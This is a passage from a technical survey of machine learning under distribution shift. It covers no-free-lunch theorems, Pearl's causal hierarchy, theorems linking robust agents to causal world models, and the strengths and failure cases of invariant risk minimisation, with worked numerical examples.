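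Two later results describe what a learner can still achieve. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies covariate shift under very strong extra assumptions, including that a small known class contains a perfect rule for the target. Even then, the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of these can be unlabelled target cases, which are easy to collect, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled ones. Learning is then possible with enough unlabelled data. Zhao describes another line of work, testable learning, in which the learner must either return a model with low target error or reject the target data as too unlike its training data. In the hospital example, such a learner could detect the children and decline to diagnose them, so the hospital would get fewer diagnoses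 rather than less accurate ones.

### When the new regime starts to supply data

The two-worlds argument assumes that the learner has seen no labelled cases from the unfamiliar region. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, examines what happens once such cases arrive. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher. In Poudel's model, the world alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime. Let π be the share of crisis cases in the training data and q the probability that a currently calm world is in crisis at the next step. For any model, the expected error at the next step minus the expected error on the training mixture is

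(q − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

Consider a model that errs on 40% of crisis cases and 10% of calm ones. If 5% of its training cases come from crises but the chance of a crisis in use is 20%, its expected error rises by 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percentage points. There is no gap if the model has the same error in both regimes or if its training data contain crises in the right proportion.

Poudel then proves a lower bound for learners that have seen only calm data. Suppose a share s of crisis cases falls in a region that never occurs in calm periods. This region holds a share q × s of future cases, and in the worse of two worlds any learner's error exceeds the best possible error by at least q × s / 2. With q = 10% and s = 40%, the region holds 4% of future cases, and the lower bound is 2%. Poudel's theorem states the bound in terms of the distance d, with a constant that is twice as large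 as it should be under the paper's definition of d. The proof supports the value given here.

This floor doesn't shrink as calm data accumulate. If the training data include some crises, however, the worst-case excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of effectively independent observations, so four times as much data halves it. Consecutive days in a market resemble each other, so a thousand days count as far fewer than a thousand independent observations. The error falls slowly because the labels in this part of the proof are noisy. If the label in the unfamiliar region is 1 in 51% of cases in one world and 49% in the other, a learner needs many cases to find out which world it is in. If the labels had no noise, one labelled case from that region would be enough in Poudel's construction, where the region is a single point.

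The persistence claim therefore holds only for calm records. Adding more of them does not lower the floor, but adding records from crises gradually removes it. The theorem does not address how quickly developers can collect crisis records and retrain on them.

Poudel also tested the model on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using 84 periods. Five kinds of learner predicted whether the index would rise or fall the next day. A penalty calculated from the share of crisis days that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap. For a penalty calculated from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Poudel concludes that a match between the training data and the future share of crises is "empirically unreachable" for a developer.

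Neither correlation is strong evidence. Poudel calculated both the gap and the first penalty by multiplying by the same quantity, the difference between the crisis shares before and after deployment, so some correlation was guaranteed. For the second penalty, Poudel used the estimated chance of moving from calm to crisis from one day to the next, but the test periods lasted two years. The second penalty's failure shows that this forecast was no use, but a forecast of the crisis share over two years might have done better.

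### No free lunch and the problem of induction

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, rather than taking the worst of several as the earlier proofs do. Suppose patients have three yes/no measurements, which gives eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels for five. There are eight ways to label the other three inputs. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these labellings matches its predictions on all three inputs, three match on two, three match on one, and one matches on none. Averaged over the eight labellings, the learner gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as it would expect to get by flipping a coin for each input.

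Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learning algorithms have the same average error if one counts only errors on inputs outside the training set and gives every possible labelling equal weight. For example, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data, is no better on this average than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm that does worst. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved similarly that any advantage a search algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by a disadvantage on another.

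This does not contradict the ordinary theory of learning. Under that theory, a rule from a small class with low error on a large training set will probably do well on new cases from the same distribution, but many of those cases may repeat inputs that the learner has already seen. Wolpert counts only unseen inputs and shows that the guarantee does not extend to them. In the terms of the two-worlds argument, he treats every unseen input as part of the unfamiliar region.

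No learner beats a coin flip here mainly because all labellings get equal weight. With 20 yes/no measurements, there are about a million possible inputs, and almost all ways of labelling them have no pattern. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. A doctor who believes that similar patients usually have similar diagnoses gives the patternless labellings very little weight, and under her weighting some algorithms are much better than others.

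Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) make a different objection in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, arguing that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as purely data-driven, a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions. Any such procedure must favour some patterns over others, and nothing in the data justifies the preference. But many standard algorithms, in their view, depend on a model that the user supplies for each application. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, needs a class of rules to choose from. One can justify the algorithm relative to that class by proving that it finds a rule nearly as good as the best in the class, without claiming that the class suits every possible world.

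*No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website devoted to these results, traces them to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote in 1739–40 that even after seeing two things constantly occur together, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. He argued that logic alone can't establish that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because using past experience to predict the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

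Hume's problem is how to justify predicting the future from past experience. The theorems show how large the error in such predictions can be, given a set of possible worlds and how much of the future lies outside past experience. They do not solve Hume's problem, because someone must still decide which worlds to count as possible.

### How far the proofs reach

A model can have a low expected error despite the floor on its worst-case error. In the hospital example with p = 0.2, suppose doctors have good grounds to be 95% confident that they are in world A. A model that follows the rule of world A then has an expected error on children of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% of all patients, although its error in world B would be 20%. The hospital may reasonably accept that risk for a routine test and refuse it where a missed diagnosis is fatal. Ben-David and colleagues write that adaptation to new distributions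 clearly works in practice, for animals and humans as well as machines. They see the main task as finding assumptions that are strong enough for a proof and that an expert in the field could judge true or false.

A difference between training and test data can even help. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) constructs problems in which a learner does better when its training data come from a different distribution than the test data. In one of them, a secret key determines the correct labels. On almost all inputs the labels look random to anyone without the key, but on a few special inputs they reveal it. A learner trained on the special inputs can find the key and use it to label every input, while one trained on typical inputs would have to break a code. The result applies only to learners with realistic computing time and assumes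 that certain codes are hard to break, as most cryptographers believe. Pérez-Guijarro asks whether more natural examples exist.

The proofs' most important limit is that they apply to every way of forming predictions. A doctor who has treated only adults and knows nothing else about children faces the same floor of p/2 as the model. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert extends the implications of his theorems to "the entire scientific enterprise".

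Physical theories can also fail when the distribution shifts. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy differs from Einstein's by less than 0.01%, so measurements on slower objects could hardly have distinguished the two. At 87% of the speed of light, Einstein's value is about 2.7 times Newton's. Although Newtonian mechanics models a physical mechanism, it failed under this shift as badly as a curve fitted to the same slow objects might have.

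A defender of the comparative claim can reply that models built on mechanisms contain information the training data lack. A physiologist may know that the disease develops in children just as it does in adults, and a model that includes this knowledge excludes world B. This is an advantage if she is right, but if she is wrong, the model errs on every child, or 20% of all patients. Tossing a coin for each child would produce half as many errors on average. Learned models also carry assumptions into unfamiliar regions. A network trained on adults will still give an answer for each child, and that answer depends on the network's design, its earlier training and the regularities it found in adults.

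The proofs therefore establish that neither learned nor mechanistic models can be guaranteed to survive every shift, but they do not support the claim that learned models are more brittle than mechanistic ones. Researchers use arguments about causal identifiability, which concern different causal structures that produce the same observations, to try to determine which extra assumptions a learner needs. Only experiments can settle whether the mechanisms that designers build in hold up after real shifts more often than the regularities that networks learn.

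## The argument that surviving a shift requires a causal model

Researchers in causal inference propose assuming that a shift changes one part of the process that generates the data and leaves the other parts working as before. A causal model describes these parts separately, so it can be used to calculate the effects of changing one of them. Some of these researchers also argue that no system can survive such shifts without a causal model.

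### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, P(y|x). Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, P(y|do(x)). The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened in a known case if something had been different.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the hierarchy's levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

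- Association: in the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones.
- Intervention: if a health official made everyone take the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody took it, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have survived with the drug. No experiment can measure this share directly, because nobody can treat those patients now.

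The official's order is also a distribution shift. A model that predicts survival for treated patients and death for untreated ones is right in about 70% of the recorded cases. Once everyone takes the drug, the model predicts survival for everyone and is right in 25% of cases.

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. They represent the world as a set of equations, one for each variable, together with random outside factors. For every such world, there is another with identical observational data in which some intervention has a different effect. Experimental data can determine all counterfactuals in special cases, such as when one variable copies another. But these cases have measure zero, which means a world drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

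Another of their examples shows that a causal effect can be undetectable in the data. Half of all patients take a drug. Half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't. In one world, the drug does nothing. In the other, a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug, but none of them take it. The records are the same in both worlds, yet giving everyone the drug would lead to 50% recovery in the first and 75% in the second.

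*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise concludes that observational data never determine the effects of all interventions without further assumptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions such data can lack. It constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length answers every observational question, but the description needed for interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Even unlimited observations would not supply the missing information. This is a worst case, so it does not show how much information is missing in a typical hospital or market.

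The theorem does not rule out causal conclusions from observational data, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It means that such conclusions need assumptions. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that blood pressure is the only thing connected with survival that influences who gets the drug. Pearl gives the formula for this situation, in which Z is the blood pressure:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

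Among treated patients, everyone with high blood pressure survives, and about 1.6% of the others do. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, so the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or 25%. This is the correct survival rate if everyone is treated, and the analyst has obtained it without an experiment. But the analyst cannot use the records to confirm the assumption about how doctors choose. If that assumption is wrong, the formula can give a wrong answer from the same data.

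### When two causal directions fit the same data

The hierarchy theorem is about the effects of actions. A model that only classifies cases does not act, but causal structure still matters for its predictions when something else changes the process that produces those cases.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients sleep poorly (X = 1), half have depression (Y = 1), and 80% have both or neither. Either poor sleep causing depression or depression causing poor sleep could produce these numbers. A second clinic has data on sleep but not on depression, and 74% of its patients sleep poorly.

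If poor sleep causes depression, and traffic noise near the second clinic keeps people awake, this is a covariate shift, and someone who sleeps well still has a 20% chance of depression. But if depression causes poor sleep, depression may have become more common, which would be a label shift. Its new rate q must then satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.74, so q is 90%. Of every 1,000 patients, 900 then have depression and 180 of these sleep well, while 80 of the 100 without depression sleep well. A good sleeper now has a 180/260, or 69%, chance of depression, so the best prediction for good sleepers changes from no depression to depression.

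Knowing the causal direction is not enough. Even if depression causes poor sleep, the change between the clinics may be in noise levels. If noise keeps awake 48% of those who would otherwise sleep well, whether or not they have depression, the share of poor sleepers is again 74%.

| Explanation for the 74% | Depression among good sleepers | Depression among poor sleepers | Accuracy of the old rule | Best possible accuracy |
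|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep causes depression; noise increased | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Depression causes poor sleep; depression increased | 69% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Depression causes poor sleep; noise increased | 20% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

The old rule predicts that poor sleepers are depressed and good sleepers are not. When depression increases, the rule's shift gap is zero, but a better-informed model would be 10 points more accurate. If depression causes poor sleep, an increase in noise lowers the old rule's accuracy by 14 points, but no other rule based on sleep does better.

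Regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance after a shift, differs from the shift gap. The most rigorous theorems linking robustness to causal models are about regret, so a model can lack the causal knowledge they require without being brittle. Acting on the wrong causal explanation can also be worse than doing nothing. For example, if noise increased and poor sleep causes depression, a clinic that switches to predicting depression for everyone sees its performance fall from 80% to 64%.

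### What low regret reveals about an agent

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines whether a system could adapt to many shifts without causal knowledge, perhaps because neural networks have other useful built-in tendencies. The paper considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and assigns a numerical value to the result. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into decisions.

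The shifts are local interventions. Each changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. Mixtures, which apply different interventions to random shares of cases, are also allowed. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain after it. Richens and Everitt prove three results for almost all tasks of this kind:

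- From the optimal policies for all these shifts, one can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the result.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model. Its error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can find policies with low regret, which grows in proportion to the model's error.

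Their proof uses the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In the sleep example, suppose some outside event makes a random share p of patients depressed, and the agent must make a prediction for a good sleeper. If poor sleep causes depression, the event does not affect sleep, so the chance that a good sleeper has depression is p + 0.2(1 − p). An optimal agent switches its prediction when p passes 37.5%. If depression causes poor sleep, the newly depressed patients also start to sleep badly, so good sleep remains stronger evidence against depression and the agent switches only at 60%. We can therefore work out the causal direction from the point at which the agent switches.

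The switching point also gives the probabilities. A switch at 37.5% implies that a good sleeper's original chance of depression was (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 20%. An agent allowed a regret of 1 percentage point of accuracy might switch anywhere between 36.25% and 38.75%, so the estimate could range from 18.4% to 21.6%. Doubling the permitted regret doubles the width of this range.

Richens and Everitt also tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes/no decision and two hidden yes/no variables. They calculated how the average error in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the permitted regret, and compared that error with the error from random guessing. The simulation checks that the method can work on imperfect policies, but it is not evidence that networks trained on real data contain causal models, because the policies came from simulated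 agents in very small environments.

Here, "has learned a causal model" means that the agent's decisions under all possible shifts contain the same information as the model, so an outsider who could observe all of them could reconstruct it. The theorem does not imply that the agent stores a graph or reasons with one.

The theorems apply only to agents that have low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables the agent cannot observe. Most users need much less robustness than that. In the earlier example with a stable and an unstable feature, a rule that follows the stable feature is right in 75% of cases however the unstable one changes, so its shift gap is zero. After a full reversal, an agent that knew about the reversal could do the opposite of what the unstable feature indicates and be right in 90% of cases. Many users would call the simple rule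 robust, but its regret of 15 points is too high for the theorems to imply that it contains an accurate causal model. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to require some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

Two other conditions exclude common situations. First, the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the result. This allows classification but excludes treatment decisions, although Richens and Everitt think the proofs can be extended. Second, the shifts must be local interventions, and some shifts don't naturally fit that description, such as a change in how people enter the dataset. The blood-test company that collected its healthy samples from students had a problem of this kind.

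Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred does not weaken the result. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

The theorems also limit what adaptation methods can achieve. If an algorithm could turn the first clinic's records into low-regret predictions for every shift, those records would have to determine whether poor sleep causes depression or the reverse. They do not, so no such algorithm exists without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the second clinic can help if its doctors know what changed. For example, if they know that an outside event raised the rate of depression, and sleep has worsened too, then depression must affect sleep. Pearl describes other methods, including some that infer causal direction from the shape of the random noise or from sudden local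 changes in the environment. Distribution shifts can therefore supply some of the causal information a learner needs to handle later shifts.

### Agents that act in a stable world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents whose actions do affect their environment. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its failure rate δ limits how far its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as that agent.

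The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Its choice shows which it treats as more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. For n greater than 1, the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must encode the probability to within about 10.5 percentage points. For 201 steps, the limit is 5.3 points. In an experiment, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot recover anything useful about these probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it is optimal.

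These probabilities describe the effects of the agent's own actions, so they are knowledge at Pearl's second level. But the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole environment and that the environment's probabilities never change. It therefore shows that general competence requires a model of the present environment, not that the model will survive a shift. The agent may also know little about rare events. If P is 1%, the limit on the error for goals of 201 steps is about 1 percentage point, as large as the probability itself.

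### Fokoué's necessity theorem

Fokoué argues for a simpler and more sweeping connection between causality and robustness. His theorem divides a model's inputs into causal features, whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose relationship with it varies. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses spurious features does badly in the worst environment, one that uses the causal features does as well as possible in every environment, and a model trained in the usual way in a single environment will use any spurious features it finds.

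Most of this follows from the definitions. In the proof, a spurious feature must change its relationship with the outcome somewhere, because otherwise it "would be invariant and hence causal". A causal feature keeps its relationship because the theorem assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome does not change. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, the substantial claim that causal relationships are the ones that stay the same.

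That assumption can fail both for causes and for other predictors. Exposure to a virus causes illness, but a vaccine can reduce the chance of illness after exposure from 60% to 10%. A model trained before the vaccine would fail even though it used a true cause. Fokoué could reply that vaccination is another cause, and that the relationship is stable once the model includes it. But records from before the vaccine could not have shown its effect, so the developers would have had to learn about it elsewhere. Conversely, a cough is an effect of illness, not a cause, but it predicts illness equally well in two hospitals if the illness is equally common and produces the same symptoms in both.

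The claim about spurious features also holds only if those features vary enough. In the earlier example with two features, a shortcut that weakened only slightly still predicted better than the stable feature, and it would do so even if the stable feature were the true cause.

A stable mechanism also does not guarantee a stable error rate. Suppose a cause makes 60% of people ill, and 5% of people without it become ill. The best predictor based on the cause is wrong for 40% of people with it and 5% of the rest. If the share of people with the cause rises from 10% to 90%, the predictor's error rises from 8.5% to 36.5%. The shift gap is 28 points, even though the causal relationship is unchanged and no predictor based on it could do better.

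One of Fokoué's simulations has the same structure as that example, with shape as the stable feature and colour as the unstable one. When colour agrees with the label in 98% of training cases, a model trained in the ordinary way is about 99% accurate before that relationship reverses and 14% accurate after, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85%. Fokoué chose the right variable for the shape-only predictor in advance, as he did in his simulation with the reversed sign. Whether predictors limited to causal features do better on real data has to be tested separately.

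Richens and Everitt assume less about what makes a predictor robust. They derive a causal model from an agent's behaviour under interventions, rather than defining robust features as causal. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that some kinds of robustness require causal knowledge, although it concerns a stricter kind of robustness than most users need.

### Causal confusion and scale

These theorems do not rule out a learner acquiring the causal model it needs. Richens and Everitt write that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn one, but that they cannot if the training data fit several models. They mention a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside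 its training distribution. Othello is an easier case than most because its rules are fixed and the moves completely determine the board.

AI safety researchers have debated whether larger models and more data would be enough in general to prevent causal confusion, in which a model is mistaken about which parts of its environment cause which others. In one sceptic's example, a model sees people's clothes but not the weather, and people wearing shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of cloudy ones. In a town where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time. In a town where 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time.

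A model trained equally on both towns learns a purchase rate of 57.5%, so it predicts a purchase in both. It is right 77% of the time in the sunnier town and 38% in the cloudier one. More records of the same kind from both towns do not help. Labeling each record with its town would help, because the model could then predict no purchase in the cloudier town and be right there 62% of the time.

Others reply that large networks receive much more context than this. A network that also receives sunscreen sales can infer the weather without a label for it, and a language model can often infer what kind of source a passage comes from. As the sceptics point out, a model trained on fixed data cannot check which hidden variable it has inferred, but it can still predict accurately as long as sunscreen sales rise with sunshine in both towns. The check matters if the relationship between sunscreen and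 sunshine later changes, or if someone uses the model to choose actions.

The example also shows that causal knowledge matters more for acting than for predicting. In a correct causal model, shorts do not make people want ice cream. Knowing this would not improve a forecast of sales, but it would stop a shopkeeper from handing out shorts to attract customers. The sceptics are most concerned about systems trained to predict and then used to make decisions, because their actions create situations that their training data do not cover.

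Both sides are unsure whether further training in the new setting would help. It might remove the confusion, or it might just replace the old shortcuts with new ones that work only in that setting.

### Causal knowledge from text and action

People learn most of their science from books and not from their own experiments, so it must be possible to gain some causal knowledge without acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of data that critics of learned models tend to treat as one. Data are passive if the learner did not choose the actions that produced them, and observational if nobody intervened. A scientific article is passive data for its reader, but it is not purely observational if it reports an experiment.

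Lampinen and colleagues tested what a passive learner can acquire by training a network to imitate an expert in an artificial world with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn to see how the others responded, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. D never influenced E in training, even indirectly, but was on the strongest causal path to E in the tests. The network carried out the experiments itself, used the new link and received nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simple rules or strategies based on correlations.

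The network did not need the new causal graph in advance because it had learned how to infer it. In Richens and Everitt's setting, by contrast, the agent must do well after a shift without gathering new evidence about the outcomes of its decisions. The network's success also depends on being able to experiment, since in follow-up tests it had to intervene in the new environment rather than only observe it.

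In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on scenes in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The rewards did not show which property mattered, and more rewards of the same kind would not have helped. Some networks were also trained to predict written explanations that mentioned only one of the properties. In test scenes where a different object was unique in each property, networks trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about colour or texture likewise tended to follow that property. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations can provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl considered missing.

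The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text and is well behind today's best models. They gave it four worked examples in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two. It then had to discover by experiment that a third property mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a carefully chosen prompt, not how it would usually behave.

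Imitation is especially weak when the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug only after a positive test that the records omit. A model trained on those records learns that a prescription indicates a positive test. If the model then prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own choice as evidence about a test that nobody ran. Lampinen and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Ortega and colleagues, who concluded that expert demonstrations alone are not enough in general to train an agent for such cases. They also note that Kosoy and colleagues found that plain imitation performed poorly on a related causal task. Lampinen and colleagues' own successes came from small causal graphs with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and they expect agents that also learn from their own actions to be more robust.

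*The Causal Description Gap* notes that recent benchmarks find language models' causal reasoning uneven, and offers its theorem as one possible explanation. But the theorem is about learning from observational data, and language models also learn from reports of experiments. Their performance could be uneven because the text lacks some causal information, in which case more text of the same kind would not help. It could also be uneven because the models fail to learn or apply information that is in the text, which better training might fix.

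A language model that can run code or operate laboratory equipment can test a causal guess before relying on it. The networks that read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 received one image and returned one probability, so they could not test whether a patient's diagnosis depended on the lettering in the corner. That information had to come from their training data or their designers.

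## Training for relationships that hold across several environments

Several training methods are based on the idea that a relationship which has held in multiple environments will probably hold in the next. For example, a network trained on X-rays from several hospitals can learn that the lettering in the corner of the image is an unreliable sign of COVID-19. If the lettering predicts the diagnosis strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, while shadows in the lungs predict it equally well at both, a developer has reason to trust the shadows at a third.

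*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier can rely on the background, but this fails for a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, whereas cows have the same shape everywhere, which suggests that shape is the more reliable feature. Developers usually lose this evidence by shuffling all their photographs together before training.

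An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a subset of the input variables that predicts the target with the same distribution of errors in every environment. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so the search is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method to find stable relationships inside a neural network.

### Invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits

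They tested their method on handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label in 75% of cases. Then they coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. The setup resembles the earlier example with a stable and an unstable feature, except that the training data come from two environments.

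Invariant risk minimisation divides the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the picture, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. The method looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that no other classifier on Φ has a lower error than w in any training environment.

Four possible representations show what the condition does:

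- Colour only: the best classifier gives the label suggested by the colour a probability of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so this representation fails.
- Colour and shape: this fails for the same reason.
- Shape only: the best classifier gives the label suggested by the shape a probability of 75% in both environments, so this representation passes.
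- Nothing: the best classifier says 50% in both, so this passes too, but its error is higher than with shape.

Shape has the lowest error of the representations that pass. The condition excludes colour here because the error measure uses probabilities. If the measure only counted wrong answers, "follow the colour" would be the best classifier based on colour in both environments, and colour would pass.

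Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that is easy to compute. They let Φ produce the final score and multiply it by a number w, which they fix at 1. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error in some environment, the score is not the best possible one for that environment. The training program therefore minimises

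Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, a model that follows colour and always claims to be 85% sure is too confident in the first environment and too cautious in the second. With the usual logarithmic error, its slopes are +0.087 and −0.087, and its squared slopes add up to 0.015. Its errors in the two environments add up to 0.845, compared with 1.125 for a model that follows shape and claims 75%, whose slopes are both zero. The shape model therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

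The researchers trained each kind of network ten times and report these average accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation reduced the shift gap from 70 points to 4, but it also lowered accuracy in the training environments by about 17 points. A developer who already knew that colour was unreliable could do better by removing it, so the method is useful when nobody knows which feature to remove.

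### Where the method breaks

Two environments may not be enough to expose a shortcut. Suppose each coloured digit also has a border whose style agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while colour agrees 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Among pictures with the same label, colour and border are independent. A representation that records only how many of the two features point to label 1 then satisfies the condition. In both environments, when the features point to the same label, that label is right 97% of the time, and when they conflict, the count leaves both labels equally likely. A classifier based on this count is right 85% of the time, so the method selects it over shape. If both features later agree with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy falls to 10%. A third training environment in which each feature agrees with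 the label 80% of the time would reveal the problem, because the label they both point to would be right only 94% of the time there, instead of 97%.

With more unstable features, more such combinations can look stable. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models that requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs, this means 199 environments for r = 1, 100 for r = 10 and 52 for r = 50. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, including the one with coloured digits.

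They tried to prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models such as neural networks but did not succeed. The condition applies only to inputs that occur in training, so a flexible network can satisfy it by using shape to classify pictures that resemble the training pictures and colour to classify all others. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) later identified major failure cases of invariant risk minimisation, as Nastl and Hardt note in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). In *Moment Alignment* (2025), Chen, Si and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that the method alone is not enough to do well in new environments.

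The penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model whose score is always zero incurs no penalty even when it is not invariant, although its high error normally rules it out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further experiments with coloured digits, including some where colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one. The penalty's failures were more visible in these than when shape was stable, so success on the original test does not show that the method finds whichever feature is stable.

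The choice of environments also matters. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a test in which each label had two colours. In one version, these appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in the first environment and 40 to 60 in the second. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training, while training on greyscale pictures worked perfectly. A likely reason is that, if no two labels share a colour, colour identifies the label perfectly in both environments whatever the ratio. The relationship between colour and label is then invariant in training, so the method does not discard it.

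### Results on realistic benchmarks

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent invariant risk minimisation, compared it with many other methods on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several environments. According to Nastl and Hardt, none of the methods systematically beat ordinary training. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data.

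Newer methods have improved on the original penalty, but the overall findings have not clearly changed. Chen and colleagues compare both the slopes of the error across environments and its curvature, or how the slopes change. They report that their method matches the best existing results on selected DomainBed datasets. They also write that a classifier that is best in every environment generally does not exist in practice unless developers train or process the features for this purpose, so they prove a version of their theorem that does not assume one exists.

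Their theorems instead assume that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. They argue that this assumption is mild because a mixture of enough simple distributions can approximate almost any other. But with a small, fixed set of environments, it excludes many shifts that users worry about. For the coloured digits, colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of the two training environments, so the theorems do not cover a test environment where it matches 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation was originally meant to extrapolate beyond such mixtures.

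*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary training often outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. It gives two reasons. The available environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, a model that uses only those features may predict poorly in the environment where it will be used.

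### Causal features against all features

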